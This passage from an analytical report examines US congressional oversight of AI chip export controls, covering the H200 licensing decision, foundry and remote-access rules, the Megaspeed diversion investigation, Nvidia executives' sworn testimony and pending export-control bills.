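The H20, which Moolenaar had wanted to keep out of China a month earlier, has about a fifth of the 910C's TPP and 25 per cent more memory bandwidth. Whether it passes depends on what "marginally" means, and he gave no figure. He could argue that it fails because of its memory bandwidth, while Nvidia could argue just as plausibly that it passes because of its TPP.

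The 10 per cent cap has a similar problem. Moolenaar gave two numbers for 2025: Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips, by Commerce's own estimate, and American companies would deploy about 14 million. If the cap applies to each year's new chips, and all chips count equally, then

10% × 14,000,000 − 200,000 = 1,200,000

so the United States could sell China 1.2 million chips in that year, or more if they were weaker than the American average. If the cap applies instead to all the computing power each country already has, the answer may be zero. In December Moolenaar cited data from the research group Epoch AI for the claim that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The same data gave China about 15 per cent, which is a fifth of the American total and already twice the cap. The data cover only part of the world's clusters, but a policy that could mean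 either a million chips a year or none needs a clearer definition.

The committee left smuggled chips out of the total, which is also odd given its concern with smuggling. Moolenaar defined China's computing power as its domestic production plus "chips sold into China". That definition leaves out the nearly three million chips that, by his own later account, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for a Huawei front company. He wanted the quality limit to cover remote access, with American cloud companies checking their Chinese customers and logging those customers' work, but he did not say whether rented computing power would count towards the 10 per cent.

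Commerce didn't adopt the threshold. The January 2026 H200 rule has fixed performance limits, and its quantity cap is much looser than Moolenaar's.

### The H200 and the Huawei argument

On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas businessman and his company had already pleaded guilty in October. The smuggling ran from October 2024 to May 2025, so prosecutors were working on at least one large case while Moolenaar wrote his letters about licensed sales. The announcement did not connect those chips with DeepSeek.

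Hours later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The Justice Department had just called such chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Exporting an H200 without a licence remained a crime, so there was no legal contradiction. But the government's plan to license the chip for sale to China made it harder to argue that smuggling it there endangered national security.

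According to press reports that Moolenaar quoted, White House officials thought Huawei was catching up. They had found that its CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's best comparable system, and they expected production of the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. Nvidia welcomed sales to vetted commercial customers as a reasonable balance. The administration's case was close to Moolenaar's own test from August, which held that selling China a slightly better chip would add little if China could make a good one in large numbers.

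His answer of 12 December, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), is the best argued of the letters. He pointed out that CloudMatrix needs more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system. He also cited an analysis by the firm TechInsights that found the 910C's critical components came from TSMC and two South Korean memory makers. With that supply cut off, Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories, and its next chip, the 910D, looked like a step backwards. If he is right, officials can learn little from the 910C about what China can make for itself. But then it also can't serve as the benchmark he proposed in August, when he cited it as China's leading chip.

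Moolenaar asked to see the evidence behind the H200 decision, with a deadline of 15 January 2026. That day the Federal Register published BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the decision into effect.

He then used the rule's conditions to argue against the sales. On 14 January he praised the requirement that exports must not delay American orders, and argued that Nvidia might be unable to meet it. The House Select Committee on China (2026) cited reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia would have to make the other 1.3 million with a scarce type of memory that its Blackwell chips also use. BIS could have tested this objection by asking Nvidia for its supply contracts.

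In the letter of 28 January that quoted Nvidia's records on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on the CCP turned to another condition, the certification that the chips will not serve military purposes. Moolenaar made two recommendations:

- BIS should issue guidance that would reliably stop military users from gaining "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek", the PLA being China's armed forces.
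- A separate Commerce office, which deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, should propose rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States.

Only the recommendation on military users concerns chip exports, and it would be hard to carry out. Moolenaar gave the example of military bodies using DeepSeek's freely downloadable models, but the H200 rule governs who may use the chips. He accepted that strict enforcement might end H200 exports to China. If he wanted that, he could have asked for a ban, which would at least have been clear to exporters.

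### A gap that BIS opened itself

When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it left companies unsure about older requirements that the rule had absorbed. One was a 2023 requirement to get a licence before selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated in guidance that this requirement had been in force all along, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

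That was a year late. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, noted that orders to Southeast Asia had surged in the meantime, though nobody knows how many of the chips went to Chinese subsidiaries. BIS also let companies that had bought chips without a licence keep using them until further notice. Moolenaar had not raised this gap in his earlier letters, so there is little reason to credit them with closing it.

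A related gap concerned foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The Chinese company Sophgo had ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if for its own products, then passed the chips to Huawei. In response, BIS issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. It requires foundries to presume that any advanced chip they make is a restricted AI chip, unless the customer or the chip meets certain conditions. But its worldwide licence requirement depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. With the Diffusion Rule unenforced, a foundry could argue that it needed no licence to ship such chips to an unvetted customer in Singapore, for example.

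Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, raised part of the problem in a June 2026 letter to Kessler, quoted by the Miami Herald. They asked BIS to address Chinese subsidiaries that order custom chips from foundries. On 17 June, BIS published answers to common questions that did not mention foundries, although the file's name referred to the foundry rule until BIS changed it. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked for every draft of that document in her 17 July letter.

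Warren's letter is better oversight than most of Moolenaar's. She invoked her right to BIS records under the 2018 act and requested three kinds by 7 August: any advice BIS had given companies on whether they needed licences, the licence files, and the foundries' quarterly reports. Those records could show whether BIS had privately told a foundry that it was free to ship. Moolenaar, who had a weaker claim to such files, asked only for a briefing.

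His own letter to Kessler, dated 6 August, is friendlier and more useful to an official who wants to fix the problem. He suggested that BIS either publish guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate licence requirement for foundries (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He added that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept to the rule, so there was no known case of diversion through this gap. He also described TSMC as facing a "potential" $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo chips. In December he had praised Commerce for "holding TSMC accountable" for them.

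In November 2026 BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and left foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is restricted, according to Morrison Foerster. This is the closest match between a request from Moolenaar and a later action by Commerce. But he was the last of the legislators in the table to ask, and BIS seems to have considered guidance for foundries before he wrote. His letter may have had more influence on how BIS closed the gap than on its decision to close it.

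### The remote-access rule

The same November rule restricted remote access, which the committee had requested in April 2025 and Moolenaar had requested again that August. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to each data centre, but sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. The rule also covers later changes of use. For example, if an operator buys chips for a Malaysian bank and then transfers them to a data centre it knows will serve Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence for the transfer, even if it had no part in the original export.

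Moolenaar had proposed letting Chinese customers rent chips below his technical threshold, subject to checks and logs, because he thought renting would keep them dependent on American technology. BIS instead limited the amount of computing power, whether it comes from weaker or stronger advanced chips.

The rule's origin makes it hard to credit the committee with it. Commerce had been finalising a "long-awaited" rule on the subject, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, but the Bureau of Industry and Security attributed the final text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A week before the rule's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according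 to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House had already passed a bill on remote access. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) but, unlike with the H20, claimed no part in it.

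## Questioning Nvidia and Commerce over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which Bessent said Commerce had been slow to restrict, is a Singapore company that runs data centres and rents out computing power. It has affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. US investigators suspect it of passing controlled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by early December 2026. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia, but only as a witness, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026).

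The government's public allegation is cautious. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) referred to "potential export control violations" and criminal conduct that "may have occurred". A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS can list a company on risk alone, so the listing is not a finding that any chip reached China.

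It is also unclear whether Megaspeed is alleged to have sent chips on to China or only to have rented them to Chinese companies without moving them there. Renting would be much harder to prosecute.

### Seventeen months from inspection to listing

The joint statement provides most of the official chronology. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told Congress about an earlier request for records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

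| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect a Megaspeed site and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
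| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the rule that adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |

The two departments issued the statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, and Commerce was defending its own record. They did not say what the inspectors found, exactly when Justice took over, or why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for 17 months after the inspection.

Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments urged Commerce for months to list Megaspeed. According to Mollman (2026), in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*, former BIS official Stephen Wilcox said it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard such advice and that BIS should have listed the company when the investigation began.

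Commerce shares decisions on listings with State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, and a majority vote is enough to add a company. On paper, the three departments on Bessent's side could have outvoted Commerce, so his account raises the question of why they didn't. Perhaps the Treasury had no vote in this case, or nobody forced a vote. A record of any votes would show how hard the other departments pushed.

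Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a public listing, because it warns the suspect. That reason was weak after June 2025, when US agents visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive. BIS could also have acted less publicly by sending an "is informed" letter to Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips.

Defending the company, an Nvidia spokesperson told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of such a letter, but said "we placed Megaspeed on our block list in June 2025" anyway. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) observed that the lack of a formal warning makes Nvidia's position easier to defend and Lutnick's harder. Nvidia still had some warning, because it knew that Commerce had checked on chips delivered to Megaspeed in late 2024, and by May 2025 BIS was asking for its sales records.

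A voluntary block is also narrower than an Entity Listing, which binds every seller. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about its sales block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant the 2025 block or a wider one that Nvidia has applied since November to companies linked to Alice Huang. If he meant the 2025 block, a server maker could have kept supplying Megaspeed without knowing Nvidia had stopped.

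### From letters to sworn answers

The Select Committee asked Nvidia for customer information by letter in April 2025, but the company's leaders did not answer questions under oath until more than 19 months later. Their testimony came after press reports in November 2026 had drawn attention to contact between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who is no relation. It was not prompted by the committee's work on DeepSeek. The contact raised security concerns because US officials suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, though China denies that she spied for it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the day BIS filed the listing.

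House committee leaders wrote to Huang, Teter and Kessler in early November and on 12 November. Senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened a separate investigation, which Law360 described in *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The Select and House Foreign Affairs Committees then interviewed Huang for 11 hours on 1 December and Teter the next day. On 3 December Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee.

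Huang and Teter both took an oath for their House interviews. Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs House Foreign Affairs, published Huang's transcript on 4 December and Teter's on 7 December. Publishing the transcripts was good practice, because the summaries they had released on the evenings of the interviews were written to persuade.

The White House gave Huang guidance that included a reminder to be "thoughtful", according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, in *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026). Meeks called this "a thinly veiled attempt" to limit the testimony. *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reported that Teter's lawyers received an instruction about executive privilege. Teter said that he had not read it, that he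 knew of no authority for it, and that it had not restricted his answers.

### Huang's position on diversion

Huang was not under oath when he said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That December, Nvidia called the story about DeepSeek's smuggled Blackwell chips "far-fetched".

His prepared statement for the interview was more careful. He said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws and had never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He also said that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge".

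Huang softened his position under questioning. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said he had seen reports of chip smuggling, did not deny that it had occurred, and called it a "complex problem". When the committees repeatedly asked whether he stood by his 2025 remark, he would not answer and referred to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures.

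Meeks went a little further, saying Huang "now agrees that some NVIDIA chips had been diverted to China". The Republicans also presented the answer as an admission, under a heading that began "Jensen Finally Admits". Both parties have some basis for this, but Huang conceded only that diversion happens, not anything about Megaspeed or what Nvidia knew. By then it was hard to deny that diversion happens. The joint statement counted 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

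His remaining defence depends on the word "believed". Under the export rules, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and investigators can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts, so not asking questions doesn't automatically protect a seller. Moolenaar and Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness", a legal term for this kind of avoidance, but they applied it to his role in national security in general, not to a particular sale.

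The chairmen also counted how often he failed to answer. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they put "I do not recall" at 138 times and "I don't know" at 122. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) likewise described him as largely evasive. The count is less informative than the list of things he could not supply, which included:

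- how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, and for how much
- what checks Nvidia had made on the company
- why Nvidia had stopped selling to it

Nvidia must have records on all of these. The committees would do better to request them, by subpoena if necessary, than to rely on a chief executive's memory for sales figures. Messages may be harder to recover, because Huang testified that he routinely deletes his. He promised to preserve those with the president and senior officials from then on.

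### Did Nvidia stop selling in June or October?

Nvidia's spokesperson and the joint statement both date the company's block on Megaspeed to June 2025. But Teter, who says he ordered the block, testified, "I'm only sure that we did it in October," as quoted in Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). He added that Nvidia had not given the government the June date and that, as far as he knew, neither department had checked it with the company. He suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting".

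Teter said he blocked Megaspeed in October because his people could not see everything at its Malaysian site. Nvidia had wanted to inspect the site, but Megaspeed replied that the Malaysian government was carrying out its own inspection, so Nvidia's staff could not open the crates.

If Nvidia acted in June, it cut off a suspect customer within weeks of BIS's request for records, but if it acted in October, Megaspeed could have kept buying through the summer, after US agents had inspected it. An October date would also undermine the government's account, since the departments cited Nvidia's June block in a statement meant to correct the record. The date in Nvidia's block list, along with its shipping records for those months, should show when the block took effect.

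Huang and Teter also disagree about when Huang found out about the block. Teter said he told Huang "right away" and that Huang "accepted it". Huang had testified a day earlier that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact". Both accounts could be true if there were two blocks, one that staff imposed in June without telling Huang and one that Teter ordered in October, but nobody at Nvidia has said there were. Otherwise, one of the men was wrong under oath.

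Huang and Teter also disagree about who was responsible. Huang told the committees that Teter handled export compliance and had "ultimate control" of it. Teter called compliance a "team and companywide effort", although he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to his legal team.

Teter was more careful than Huang about whether diversion had occurred. He said Nvidia had not physically verified every chip at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale or later diversion. He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers, which is few for a data-centre company, but tolerating that many missing chips at each of many customers could hide a lot of smuggling.

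### Teter's approach to BIS

The most serious allegation against Commerce is that it let Nvidia interfere with the investigation. The New York Times reported in November that Teter had contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and told them he had Kessler's permission. Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report under the headline *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

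According to Teter's sworn account, he learned in 2025 of a meeting between Alice Huang, Jensen Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer about a Singaporean government investigation into Alice Huang. He said he understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and soon afterwards told Kessler that Nvidia had a "strange issue". Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the investigation, they said it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case.

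A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not "explicitly" authorised the contact beforehand. When the investigators told Kessler about it, the official said, he instructed them to proceed "strictly by the book". Both this account and Teter's could be true, because Kessler could have told Teter whom to call without approving what he would ask. But if a company's top lawyer tells an investigator that the head of the bureau sent him, the investigator may reasonably take it as a hint, whatever Kessler intended.

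Nvidia says it routinely talks to BIS. Teter testified that he was also offering to provide information and did not think he had encouraged or discouraged an Entity Listing. If his account is right, the investigators refused his request and Nvidia learned nothing. His motive is less clear. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility".

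Whether the contact stalled the case depends largely on when Justice took it over. Justice had asked Commerce for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). If Justice took over in June or July 2025, BIS's agents had already given up the lead when Teter called, and a pause in their work would be unremarkable, but the pause would need an explanation if the transfer came months later. Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick on 19 November when and why the case had moved to Justice, and whether Nvidia had received any non-public information.

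Teter's testimony also revealed how closely Kessler worked with Nvidia on the H200. In early 2026 Kessler sent Teter draft security conditions for sales to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call between US government departments. House Foreign Affairs overstated this when it announced that Chinese military companies had "helped write" the conditions. Teter described comments on a draft, and it is not clear which edits BIS accepted. Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but it is much less common for the seller to speak for the buyers the conditions are meant to restrain.

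Democrats have also focused on Nvidia's access to the White House. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut wrote to Huang on 7 December about Nvidia's contributions to President Trump's ballroom project. A Senate subcommittee found that the company committed $5 million in October 2025 and paid another $20 million a few weeks later. Trump announced the H200 decision five weeks after the second payment. Blumenthal said the sequence had "every hallmark of a pay-to-play scheme", but the timing alone cannot show that the money influenced the decision.

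### Lutnick and Kessler

Both published transcripts are of Nvidia executives, although the main unanswered questions are about Commerce. Lutnick is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, has ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed. He also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has issued since January 2025, which would test Nvidia's claim that it never got a formal warning.

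Republicans have been among Lutnick's harshest critics. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, is prepared to withhold money from it. The White House says Trump has "complete confidence" in Lutnick.

Kessler may be the more useful witness, because he spoke to Teter and oversaw the investigators. Mast has said legislators have questions for him, and Wilcox suggested subpoenas for Kessler and other senior officials. Without Kessler's testimony, Congress has only accounts from Teter and an unnamed official of what Kessler authorised.

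### Four bills

When they released Huang's transcript, Moolenaar and Mast said that Congress "must act to pass export control legislation before the end of the year" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January lapses and has to be reintroduced. Four bills would change the controls in different ways.

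The Chip Security Act is the closest fit to the Megaspeed case. It would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Nvidia objects that building controls into chips creates weaknesses that hackers could exploit. This objection is strong against a "kill switch" that disables a chip remotely, but weaker against a location check. A location check would not have found chips crated in Malaysia, because a chip has to be running to respond, but it could have alerted Nvidia that the chips had never come online where Megaspeed was supposed to install them.

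The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for the use of controlled chips over a network. The House passed it in January 2026, and it still needs Senate approval. The bill overlaps with BIS's November rule but would give the bureau clearer authority over renting access to the chips.

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip exports to China somewhat like large arms sales. Commerce would have to notify Congress before licensing them, and Congress would have 30 days to block a sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026. The bill targets licensed sales, such as those of the H200, so it would have done little about a buyer in Singapore. Nvidia's argument about losing the Chinese market to Huawei applies most directly to this bill.

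The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, and would extend American restrictions to their companies if they did not. The bill is relevant to the dispute over Huawei because it would affect how many chips China can make for itself, but it has no bearing on Megaspeed.
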